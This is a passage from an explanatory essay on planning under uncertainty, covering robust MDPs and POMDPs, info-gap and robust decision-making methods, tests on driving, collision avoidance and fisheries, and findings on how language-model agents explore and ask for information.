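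Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does fit. The agent keeps a set 𝒫 of distributions, works out the lowest expected utility of each action across the set, and takes the action for which this figure is highest:

max over a of (min over P in 𝒫 of E[utility of a under P])

The last column of the table shows that this maxmin rule picks red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second.

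They derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had derived his. Their main new axiom is that an agent who is indifferent between two bets should like a random mixture of them at least as much. With the coin of unknown bias, a bet on heads and a bet on tails both have an unknown chance of winning. An agent who tosses a separate, fair coin to decide which bet to take wins with probability ½ whatever the bias. Under Savage's theory, an agent indifferent between the two bets must also be indifferent between either bet and the mixture. Bradley and Drechsler see nothing irrational in preferring the mixture, because it fixes the chance of winning.

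### Moving uncertainty from one place to another

A designer who wants to keep a single distribution can try to convert one kind of uncertainty into another. The designer who did not know whether the office building was busy or quiet did this by adding a hidden variable for the type of building. Bradley and Drechsler argue that an agent can usually make such a conversion only by making the uncertainty more severe, meaning that the agent has less information on which to base a judgement.

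Their example is a person who wonders whether an umbrella will keep off the rain. This is outcome uncertainty, because the umbrella may have holes or the wind may turn it inside out. The person can try to remove it by describing the state of the world in more detail, including the wind's speed and direction and the umbrella's quality, but Savage himself conceded that nobody could plan even a picnic by listing every relevant contingency. A shortcut is to define a state as "whatever conditions make the umbrella work". The outcome in that state is certain, but the person has to give a probability to a state defined only by its effects. Alternatively, the person can describe the outcome vaguely, as "having an umbrella in the rain". That outcome is also certain, but the person is now uncertain about its value, which depends on how wet and cold they get.

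They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound. They support the claim with a series of cases rather than a proof, and the added difficulty is not always great. A company that had put robots in 500 buildings could use its records to estimate the probability that a building is busy. For a first building, nobody has data on the probability of the hidden variable, so the designer has only moved the problem from the transition probabilities to the starting belief.

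A designer who suspects that the list of states is incomplete can add a state called "anything else", but has no basis for assigning it a probability or predicting what each action would lead to in that state. Sets of distributions do not solve this problem, since they also need a list of states.

### Intervals in place of probabilities

A robust MDP replaces each transition probability with a range. Badings and colleagues give an example in which an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible probability of reaching the first state is 0.6, not 0.5, because the second has a probability of at most 0.4 and the two must add up to 1. If the first state is worth 10 points and the second nothing, the action is worth 6 in the worst case and 8 in the best. An agent that maximizes its worst-case value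 would therefore choose a safe alternative worth 7.

The objective is the max-min one that defines robustness in the strict sense. A planner can reach it by working backwards as in an ordinary MDP, with one extra step:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)]

V(s) is the guaranteed value of state s, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions that the intervals allow. In effect, the agent plays a game against nature, in which the agent chooses the action and the least favourable probabilities then apply.

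This calculation is quick only if nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other, which Badings and colleagues call the rectangularity assumption. A planner can then solve a robust MDP in polynomial time if the sets are also convex, as intervals are. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard.

The rectangularity assumption can make the agent too cautious. Suppose cleaners have waxed one of two corridors, and nobody knows which. A robot gets through the waxed corridor with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.9, so a route through both succeeds with probability 0.45 whichever one they waxed. A rectangular model allows both corridors to be waxed, which lowers the worst case to 0.25. The planner would therefore prefer another route that succeeds with probability only 0.4.

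Most solution methods also assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and is unsure only of their probabilities. Probability intervals do not help if the designer has overlooked a possible transition, such as a fall down an open stairwell.

The intervals can come from data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a range that contains the true probability with 95% confidence, by allowing an error on either side of

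√[ln 40 ÷ 2n]

where n is the number of observations. Suppose the designer has records of 100 trips past the stairwell with one fall, and a fall loses 100 points. At a 1% risk, the shortcut averages 8.9 points, which beats the safe route's 8. But the inequality allows an error of 0.136, so the risk could be almost 15%, and the shortcut's guaranteed average is only −6. A robust planner takes the safe route, and would need about 27,600 trips with the same proportion of falls before it switched. Badings and colleagues warn that the inequality is usually very conservative, so a sharper method would need fewer.

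### Robust POMDPs

Robust planning is harder when the agent cannot see the state. Recent work has focused on finite lists of models, one of which is true and stays true throughout. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of experts who disagree about how an endangered bird population responds to protection. A manager who does not want to favour any expert can look for the policy with the best worst-case result across the experts' models.

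One method adds a hidden variable for the true model, as the designer of the office robots did, but leaves its probabilities open and assumes the worst ones. An ordinary solver already computes the best expected reward for every possible starting belief, so the remaining step is to find the belief with the lowest such reward. In the tiger problem, this belief gives each side a probability of ½. An agent that assigns no probabilities to where the tiger starts should therefore follow the same lead-of-two rule as one that thinks both sides are equally likely.

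Robust policies may also have to randomise. If the agent in the tiger problem had to open a door immediately, flipping a coin would give it the highest guaranteed expected reward.

Bovy and colleagues tested their algorithm on small versions of a standard problem in which a robot must find out which rocks are worth sampling. The robust policy's guaranteed reward was close to what an agent could get if it knew the true model, and far above the worst result of assuming the wrong one. The algorithm took 2 to 5 times as long as solving each model separately when there were two models, about 5 and 18 times as long in two problems with three models, and 65 times as long with four. It had not finished some versions of the bird problem with only four or five states after an hour.

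Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, handle much longer lists by giving up the guarantee of finding the best policy. In their main example, an agent must cross a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. The agent cannot see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row, and wind sometimes blows it south. A policy designed for one obstacle location hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two cases. Their program found a policy with just two memory states that has at most about a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle in any of the three places.

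The program repeatedly finds the model in which the current policy does worst, then adjusts the policy to do better in that model. It uses what the models have in common to find the worst one without checking each. On a list of 131,000 models, the best competing method's worst-case score was about 64% of the program's.

They also tried choosing a model at random instead of searching for the worst one, as domain randomization does. With 140 models, this did almost as well. With 131,000, it did much worse and its results fluctuated widely during training, presumably because a random draw seldom picks the few difficult models. The search has drawbacks too. On a list of 1,600 models, training on a random ten gave a worst-case score 23% better than an hour's training on the full list. Galesloot adds in AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments*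 (2025) that all these results come from simulated worlds with discrete states.

*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) extends the game against nature to goals over an endless run, such as returning to a charging station again and again.

A designer who already has a policy can ask instead how wrong the model may be before the policy stops working. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, provide algorithms that answer this for errors in the observation model, such as those caused by a sensor that has drifted out of calibration. The tiger problem is simple enough to work out by hand. If the agent hears correctly with probability q, the lead-of-two rule earns an average per door, after subtracting the points lost by listening, of

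(110q² − 2) ÷ (q² + (1 − q)²) − 100

This is about 4 when q is 0.85 and reaches zero when q is about 0.79. A designer who only wants to avoid losing points therefore does not need to know the exact accuracy, only that it is above 79%.

### Two plans and three futures

A small example shows how the rules differ. A decision maker must choose between two plans without knowing which of three futures will occur. The table lists each plan's regret, which is how far its payoff falls short of the better payoff in the same future.

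| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Maximin, the version of the maxmin rule that uses no probabilities, picks B because B's lowest payoff is higher than A's. Minimax regret, which picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, also picks B, because the largest possible regret is 5 points for B and 22 for A.

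Now suppose the first two futures are equally likely and the third has probability p. The expected values are

- plan A: 10 − 30p
- plan B: 5.5 − 3.5p

and A is better whenever p is below about 0.17.

A Bayesian, who thinks that rational agents should have a precise probability for everything, will object that both rules pick B however small p is. If p is one in a thousand, A averages 9.97 and B about 5.5, so the decision maker gives up almost half the expected payoff to avoid a remote possibility. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, cite the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle the probabilities. He still advises making the best estimate one can and maximising expected value.

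Using a set of probabilities reduces the caution, but the Bayesian can then raise a second objection, that someone has to choose the set. If the decision maker considers values of p from 0.05 to 0.15, the lowest expected value is 5.5 for A and about 5.0 for B, so the maxmin rule picks A. If the range extends to 0.20, the figures are 4.0 and 4.8, and the rule picks B. The decision depends on the upper end of the range, which is as much a judgement as any single probability. The tiger problem adds to the Bayesian's case, since the robust agent there behaved exactly like one with a precise prior, which was determined by the worst case.

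Giving a range for a probability requires less knowledge than giving a precise value. Evidence that cannot show whether p is 0.10 or 0.12 may still show that it is below 0.15, in which case A is the better plan. If the evidence allows anything from 0.05 to 0.30, a best estimate of 0.12 still favors A, but it does not show that a small change in the estimate would reverse the choice. Bradley and Drechsler also reject the premise behind Savage's argument, that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. Someone who cannot judge how probable the futures are may have no ranking of A and B that could be consistent or inconsistent.

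This answers the demand for precise probabilities better than it defends the maxmin rule. Bradley and Drechsler call that rule arguably too conservative, and suggest averaging over the set or weighting the highest and lowest expected values. Mogensen and Thorstad object that a rule based only on the highest and lowest values ignores everything in between. In the example, the most useful result is the threshold of 0.17, which shows the decision maker what to find out and can be calculated without choosing a set or a prior.

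### Robust decision making

Around 2000, policy analysts at the research organisation RAND developed a method for finding such thresholds in much larger problems. Robert Lempert and his colleagues call it robust decision making and intend it for deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

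Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a study of climate policy that Robalino and Lempert published in 2000, which compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. The analysts simulated an economy of varied consumers and firms and used past research to set a range for each uncertain quantity. There were too many possible combinations to run, so they used a search program to select 1,611 to represent them. They then identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and recorded the regret of each policy in each simulated future.

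The combined policy did better than a tax alone if consumers and firms had different preferences and if new technology either became cheaper with wider use or let its users learn about its benefits. The analysts introduced probabilities only after finding these conditions. They mapped which policy was best for each combination of the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A minister and an adviser could therefore disagree about the exact probabilities and still agree on the policy.

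The last step is to search the full range of possible futures for those in which the recommended policy fails. Analysts can use these failures to design a better policy, then repeat the process. This matters because the other rules choose only from the original plans. If plan A fails only in the third future, for example, the best response may be a new plan that combines plan A with insurance against that future.

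*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a simple simulation to compare maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle, and three kinds of robust strategy. In the simulation, a community gains by letting pollution run into a lake, but above some unknown level of pollution the lake becomes eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients), perhaps irreversibly. The first kind of robust strategy accepts less than the best possible performance in order to depend less on assumptions, the second aims for acceptable results in a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open.

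All three definitions of robustness led to similar strategies on this problem. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from. They also thought that the robust approaches kept the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. However, they studied a lake with an unknown and possibly irreversible threshold, which is the kind of problem that favours caution. A later study of a similar lake, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, found that the plan with the highest expected utility performed much worse under deep uncertainty.

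### Being good enough in as many cases as possible

Robust satisficing means setting a standard for a good enough outcome and choosing the option that meets it under the widest set of circumstances. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends it as a replacement for maximising expected utility when the probabilities are too uncertain.

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory makes "widest" precise. The analyst starts from a best estimate û and draws larger and larger regions U(α, û) around it, where α measures how far the truth may lie from the estimate. The robustness of a decision q is the largest α for which its outcome is still good enough everywhere in the region:

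robustness of q = max {α : outcome of q ≥ required level for every u in U(α, û)}

Suppose the seller who bought items for 2 and sold them for 10 estimates demand at 100 and needs a profit of at least 300. An order of 100 items meets this target if demand is at least 50, so demand can fall 50 below the estimate, and the order's robustness is 50. An order of 150 needs demand of at least 60, so its robustness is only 40. The seller should therefore prefer the smaller order, and can reach this conclusion without assigning probabilities to demand.

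In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich proves that the theory's measure of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin model, and the same as an older measure called the radius of stability. That challenges the theory's novelty more than its usefulness. His more serious objection is that the measure is local, meaning it depends only on how far demand, for example, can move from the estimate before a plan fails. Suppose demand could be anything from 0 to 1,000 and the estimate of 100 is little more than a guess. One plan works if demand is between 60 and 140, and another works if it is between 70 and 1,000. Their robustness is 40 and 30, so info-gap theory ranks the first plan higher, even though it works in 8% of the range and the second works in 93%.

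Staying close to the estimate makes sense if the estimate is good, but info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, when the analyst has least reason to trust the estimate. I think Sniedovich is right about this, although comparing 8% with 93% treats every part of the range as equally important, which looks very much like assuming that all levels of demand are equally likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise this problem for robust satisficing in general. Its supporters reject precise probabilities, yet they need some way to measure sets of cases to say that a plan is good enough in "more" of them. If the cases are probability distributions, the measure seems to be a probability of probabilities, which can be averaged into a single probability. For example, someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 should act as if it were 0.2, which is enough to choose plan B by ordinary expected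 value.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply to the objection that measuring a set of distributions amounts to assigning probabilities to them. A measure is a probability only if exactly one of the cases is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is vague, the correct state of mind is the whole set of distributions, and no member of it is the true one. Measuring the set would not then assign probabilities to its members. But supporters of robust decision making often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that one distribution is true. They also usually count futures rather than distributions, and exactly one future will occur. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection is harder to answer in that case.

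They also defend counting the cases in which a plan is good enough, rather than those in which it is best, by comparing each distribution to a voter. Suppose 40% of voters favour a carbon tax and 60% favour combining it with a subsidy. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax will win. If voters can instead approve of every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version will also approve of the other, so the split does not hurt the combination's chances. Policies are especially vulnerable to this problem because an analyst can divide any of them into any number of versions.

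The argument works only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed level, and robust decision making usually measures regret instead. A plan's regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose someone adds a plan C to the earlier table that pays 40 in the first future and loses 40 in each of the others. The largest regret is now 30 for A, 34 for B and 50 for C, so adding C changes the minimax regret choice from B to A, even though C itself is not chosen. Mogensen and Thorstad add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect were already unavoidable, every policy would have low regret even though the outcome would be catastrophic.

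They stop short of endorsing robust satisficing, since other voting systems might do better still and need no standard of acceptability. They also cannot yet check whether these methods lead to better long-term outcomes, because the policies the methods are meant to guide will take decades or centuries to play out.

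## How much is lost in practice: tests of both approaches on the same task

Testing both approaches on the same task can show how much an agent loses in practice by ignoring uncertainty, which the proofs of unlimited losses do not. Engineers can run such tests on short tasks and count the failures, whereas climate policies take decades to show results. Researchers have compared methods on freeways, in airliners and in fisheries, and the differences range from almost nothing to the collapse of a fish stock.

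### Changing lanes among unfamiliar drivers

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car that must cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. The car's planner receives the exact position and speed of each nearby vehicle, but not its driver's traits, such as preferred speed, politeness, and preferred gap (2 seconds for a timid driver, 1 second for an aggressive one).

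Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested five planners on the task. All five used the same search method, so differences in the results came mainly from how each planner treated the hidden traits. The researchers counted how often the car reached the left lane in time, and how often any vehicle had to brake hard or slowed below 15 metres per second. They tried five penalties for unsafe events and ran 5,000 simulations for each.

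| What the planner assumes about other drivers | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone is typical | Often reaches the lane, but with many unsafe events |
| Each driver's traits change at random at every step | Can be very safe, but never reaches the lane more than 80% of the time |
| Each driver's traits match the current best guess | Usually better than the two above, but still overconfident |
| The traits are uncertain now but known after the next step (QMDP) | Better than the best guess when traits are hard to infer |
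| The traits stay uncertain while the car keeps learning about them | As good as QMDP or better |

The planner with a full belief typically halved the rate of unsafe events or raised the success rate by half compared with the first two planners. The second planner represents uncertainty, but it wrongly treats a driver's character as redrawn at random at every moment, so it cannot learn that a driver who has just made room will probably do so again.

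Raising the penalty for unsafe events did not always make the overconfident planners safer. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that a more cautious car takes longer to change lanes, which leaves more time for events its model fails to predict. In the cases they checked, hard braking per kilometre became less frequent as the penalty rose, which fits this explanation.

The advantage of a full belief over a best guess depended on how strongly drivers' traits were correlated. In one version of the test, a single level of aggressiveness determined all of a driver's traits, so a planner could infer the rest from the driver's speed. The best-guess planner did almost as well as one that knew every driver's traits from the start. In another version, the traits were independent, so a fast driver might be polite or rude. QMDP then did much better than the best guess, and the full belief did much better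 than QMDP, but all three fell well short of the planner that knew the traits.

The best-guess planner did better with a crude estimator that tracked only aggressiveness than with a more accurate description of the drivers, even when the drivers' traits were in fact independent.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer then gave the planners wrong assumptions about drivers. Errors about how strongly the drivers' traits were correlated had little effect on performance. Performance fell significantly when real drivers varied more than the planners expected, with preferred gaps of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds instead of 1 to 2, but barely fell when drivers varied less than expected. A designer who is unsure how much drivers vary should therefore assume a wide range.

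### Two collision avoidance systems

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. TCAS projects both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and selects the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough vertical distance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 if both do and their pilots obey. A set of rules without a probabilistic forecast can therefore remove most of the danger.

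The rules work less well when people do not behave as the designers assumed. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. The other crew descended as TCAS instructed. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had detected that one aircraft was not complying and told the other to climb. Engineers later added a rule for this situation.

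ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, starts from an MDP. In the version that tells pilots to climb or descend, the state consists of the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they meet horizontally and the last instruction given. The model assigns probabilities to the other aircraft's accelerations and to the pilot's delay in responding. A near-collision has a large penalty, while an alert or a change of instruction has a small one. A program works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and stores the expected total penalty for every instruction in every state. In 2012, this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

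In flight, the system updates its belief about the state every second and applies QMDP to the table to choose an instruction. QMDP ignores the value of information, but this probably matters little here because new sensor readings arrive every second whatever the pilot does. Using the table, the system even delays its instruction in some cases, which TCAS does not do. If the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, waiting to see which will end up higher can be better than ordering a climb that the system may have to reverse.

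*Adaptive Stress Testing* compares a late development version of ACAS X with TCAS in simulated encounters. In a near-collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Number of encounters | Near-collisions per million, TCAS | Near-collisions per million, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 million | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| 75.2 million | 436 | 363 | 17% |
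| 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

The largest improvement came in the set where near-collisions were most common. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also reports less unnecessary disruption on another set of about 293,000 encounters, where ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS and reversed its instructions 46% less often. ACAS X therefore did not achieve its extra safety by issuing more warnings, as TCAS could if a designer made its rules more sensitive.

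Tests of an earlier prototype show how these gains depend on the model. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the prototype had just over half the near-collision risk of TCAS, and issued 56% fewer alerts when aircraft were in level flight, safely separated by 500 feet. But when aircraft approached parallel runways, it issued 10,363 alerts, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. The designers had not included parallel approaches in the model, so the optimised table produced alerts for routine landings as if they were possible threats.

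Two features of these comparisons probably favor ACAS X. First, one of the datasets Kochenderfer and colleagues used consisted of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. Any system that alerts in different situations will appear to alert less often on such a set, even if it issues as many alerts overall. Second, the designers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X by hand and by automatic search, as Katz and colleagues describe, so some of the improvement may come from tuning rather than from its use of probabilities. However, engineers had also refined TCAS for decades and found it hard to reduce its unnecessary alerts without making it less safe.

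### Counting fish

Fishery managers set catch limits without knowing exactly how many fish there are. *Rebuilding global fisheries under uncertainty* (Memarzadeh, Britten and colleagues, 2019) projected the future of 109 fish stocks under different ways of setting those limits. In these projections, an average of 55% of stocks recovered by mid-century under current practices, compared with 85% under a POMDP that accounted for measurement error. The POMDP also produced higher economic returns. In *Artificial Intelligence Helps Manage Global Fisheries* (Hill), Britten attributes the increase mainly to a better chance of avoiding population collapse.

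A companion study, *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018), shows how the collapses happen. It compares three policies on a simulated stock that grows by an unpredictable amount each year:

- Constant escapement: catch everything above a target level, and nothing if the stock is below it.
- A cautious quota: catch a fixed share of the estimated stock, set 20% below the share that would give the largest sustainable catch.
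- A POMDP policy: update a belief after each year's count, and choose the catch with the best long-term result under that belief.

William Reed proved in 1979 that constant escapement is optimal under fairly general conditions, even if growth is unpredictable, and that the best target is the same as it would be without randomness. This resembles the certainty-equivalence results for control systems. But Reed assumed that managers know the size of the stock exactly when they set the catch.

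In the simulations, constant escapement and the POMDP policy gave almost identical results when counts were exact. With moderate measurement error, constant escapement left even fewer fish than the cautious quota, and many of its stocks died out. With the same error, the POMDP policy kept the average stock near the target and earned about as much as constant escapement does with exact counts. The tested errors were no larger than 15%, while the average error in real stock assessments was about 36% according to one analysis.

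Suppose the target is 50% of the largest stock the sea can support, the last four counts were 51, 54, 49 and 51, and the next is 75. Constant escapement sets a catch of 25, which would leave only about 26 if the true stock is still 51. Counts are as likely to be too low as too high, but only the high errors can destroy the stock. If the count were 25 too low, the manager would close the fishery for a year and the fish would still be there afterwards.

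A manager who remembered the earlier counts would be suspicious of the 75. If the estimate from the earlier counts is 51 with a standard deviation of 5, and a single count has a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate after the new count is about 56. Constant escapement applied to that estimate would allow a catch of only 6. This manager would still plan as if the best estimate were exact, but would avoid most of the mistake.

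The simulations did not include such a manager. Both methods compared with the POMDP used only the latest count, so the study measures the loss from relying on a single measurement rather than the loss from planning on a good estimate. When a new count was close to the POMDP's prediction from earlier counts, the POMDP's catch was about the same as under constant escapement or slightly smaller. This suggests that much of its advantage came from using past counts, but showing how much would require a comparison with such a manager.

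As in the driving tests, overestimating uncertainty did little harm. When measurements were exact, a POMDP policy that assumed they were poor did almost as well as constant escapement, which is optimal in that case.

Other ecological studies found smaller effects. In *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries*, the quality of the stock assessments made only a small difference to how well each simulated policy performed and did not change the policies' ranking. *Which States Matter?* compares two policies for managing a simulated sea otter population. One treated every observation as correct and never paid for monitoring, while the other allowed for errors and could monitor. The second did better at first, but the two did equally well in the long run. Sea otter populations grow quickly towards the limit their habitat can support, and observation errors affected only two of the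 states in this simplified model.

### What makes the gap large

The contrast between otters and fish suggests that permanent harm is one of the main reasons for a large gap. Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake in 5% of years. Over 50 years, a fishery gets an average of 47.5 years of catch if the population recovers from each mistake within a year, but 17.5 if the first mistake destroys the stock. The mistakes are equally frequent in both cases, so a test of how accurately the manager estimates the stock would not reveal the difference.

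The measure of performance can hide this kind of harm. In the fishery simulations, the cautious quota also led to some collapses, but they had little effect on its economic score because they usually came late and the score gave less weight to later years. The gap between the policies would be larger for a manager who cared more about the distant future.

If erring in one direction does much more harm than erring in the other, the gap between the two approaches can be large even when no mistake has a permanent effect. The seller who ordered the average demand lost money this way, although mistakes in one order did not carry over to the next. In collision avoidance, an unnecessary alert distracts a pilot, while a missing one can kill everyone on board. Designers of a system that plans for a single flight path can compensate with safety margins, but wide margins produce alerts in ordinary traffic,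 a problem TCAS had.

The time available for correction also matters. Collision avoidance systems usually issue instructions 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, and the pilot may take five of those seconds to respond, so the system can reverse a wrong instruction perhaps once. By contrast, on many tasks the replanner that won the 2004 planning competition could ignore unlikely effects of its actions because it could usually try again.

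QMDP never acts just to gain information, but this did little harm on the simulated freeway, where the car could observe other drivers without taking any extra action. Planning with the full belief was clearly better only when drivers' traits were independent, because a driver's speed then revealed little about their other traits.

Information is worth paying for only if it can improve a decision. The otter managers had to pay for monitoring, and the policy that never paid for it lost nothing in the long run. A designer deciding whether a simpler planner is good enough therefore has to consider what the agent would do differently if it knew more, as well as how hard it is to find out.

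These conditions are a reasonable explanation of the results, but the experiments did not establish it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer varied only the correlation between traits in the driving task, which is good evidence that the correlation matters. But none of these studies made the same fishery reversible or gave the same pilots more time. The fish, otter and aircraft problems differ in many other ways, some of which may also affect the size of the gap.

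### Simulators that share the planner's assumptions

Most of these tests ran in simulators whose uncertainty closely matched the planner's model. In the main driving tests, the planner's model used the true distribution of drivers' traits and the true equations governing their behaviour. In the fishery simulations, it used the true equations for population growth and, in most runs, the true size of the measurement errors. This favours explicit modelling, because a belief is most useful when the probabilities behind it are right. A best-guess planner that forms its estimate from the same model also benefits, but less, because it uses less of the model.

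The portfolio study, in which no optimising model consistently beat an equal split, removed this advantage by using real market returns.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's tests with wrong assumptions only partly address the problem. They changed the range of the drivers' traits and the correlation between those traits, but every simulated driver still obeyed the same equations, which traffic engineers had designed to reproduce the flow of large numbers of vehicles. The drivers had fixed characters and no changing intentions. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call this the main weakness of their study. The extra alerts on parallel approaches show what can happen when a model omits a situation that occurs in reality.

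Simulation can also make the gap look too small. No vehicle could crash on the simulated freeway, because Sunberg and Kochenderfer found no suitable model of how people drive just before a collision. They counted hard braking instead of crashes. If some of the hard braking would have been a fatal crash on a real road, the results understate the harm done by an overconfident planner.

Engineers can search a simulator for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a program that learns which pilot manoeuvres are most likely to lead to a near-collision even when both aircraft carry a prototype of ACAS X. The program found near-collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system issued its instruction but before the pilots began to respond, so one pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft. These sequences were extremely unlikely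 under the model of normal flight. Such a search can find weaknesses, but engineers still need that model to judge which ones matter.

Real-world tests are slow when failures are rare. According to Katz and colleagues, jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year and have about one mid-air collision every 650 million hours. To distinguish a 20% reduction in collisions from chance with reasonable confidence, engineers would need to see roughly 180 collisions under the older system, which would take over 1,500 years.

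Flight tests can still reveal errors in the model. The ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to correct its simulations. It then spent nine months testing the system on flights across the United States, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

Fishery managers cannot run such tests. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* applies the three policies to historical records of Argentine hake and European plaice. When the estimated number of plaice rose in the mid-1980s, constant escapement would have doubled the catch, while the POMDP policy would have raised it only modestly. The records cannot show what would have happened to the fish under either policy. Even the recovery of fish stocks is disputed, because the apparent success of recent management depends on how analysts average over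 stocks that differ widely (Britten, Duarte and Worm, 2021, *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*).

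## What the dispute means for the design of AI agents

Many AI agents now run on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. At each step, the model receives its instructions and a record of the agent's actions and observations, then writes the next action. It usually receives no list of possible states or their probabilities, and it states no belief unless asked. In principle, an agent can compute its belief from the record alone. Researchers ran many experiments in 2025 and 2026 to test whether these agents act as if they do this. Most of the tested models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may score higher.

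### Looking before acting

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that GPT-4 explored reliably in a simple gambling task only when they summarised its past results for it and told it to reason step by step. Later models still explore too little in harder tasks. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an agent searches a tree for the node with the highest reward. Some branches start well but hardly improve, while others start badly and end with the best rewards. With 36 looks, GPT-5 reached 58% of the highest possible reward on average. A program of a few lines, which picks nodes at random but favours branches that have given high rewards so far, reached 94%. With 60 looks, the figures were 77% and 97%.

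The program has no belief about the rest of the tree, so its success does not support giving agents such a belief. General ability does not explain the results either, since Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than GPT-5, scored 95% with 60 looks. The models also improved when the researchers split the looks among several independent attempts and kept the best result. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that splitting cannot help an agent that already explores optimally, so the models were committing to branches too early.

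*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore three text-based worlds without a task, and measured the share of important places, objects and rules each agent discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and three small open models found between 22% and 31%. The researchers then gave each explorer's notes to the same small model and tested it on tasks in those worlds. Opus's notes raised that model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from the three open models lowered it.

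Training on tasks alone reduced exploration, cutting the share of possible discoveries that Qwen3-4B made from 28.5% to 18.8%. Advocates of learned behaviour expect training to correct any neglect of uncertainty that lowers the reward, but an agent that trains in familiar worlds may gain little by exploring. Ye and colleagues then rewarded discoveries instead of completed tasks in one of every six training episodes. The model's success rate on tasks rose to 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone, and to 79.5% if it could explore first. The model learned to explore, but only after the designers noticed that it wasn't exploring enough and rewarded it for doing so.

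Agents also neglect to ask people for information they need. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested eight models on tasks that depended on rules they could have asked about earlier. By default, the models solved 15.0% to 23.7% of these tasks, compared with 82.5% to 96.7% when they were given the rules. They therefore mostly lacked the information rather than the skill. Settings meant to make them ask raised their scores by at most 11.9 points.

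An agent that asked about everything would waste people's time. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test that scores questions by how much they matter to the decision. The test frames each decision as an optimisation problem, which makes it possible to calculate how much regret could result from not knowing a given fact. It also includes facts that leave the best plan unchanged, to check whether the agent can tell them from facts that matter.

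How long an agent should gather information before acting depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares agents that commit early with more cautious ones in two text games. The two were about equally accurate. Early commitment needed far fewer calls to the language model when common sense was a good guide, but otherwise it saved few calls and failed more often. The paper recommends committing early when prior knowledge is reliable and the agent can recover easily from failure, which is consistent with the replanning competitions' results on dead ends.

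### Revising beliefs

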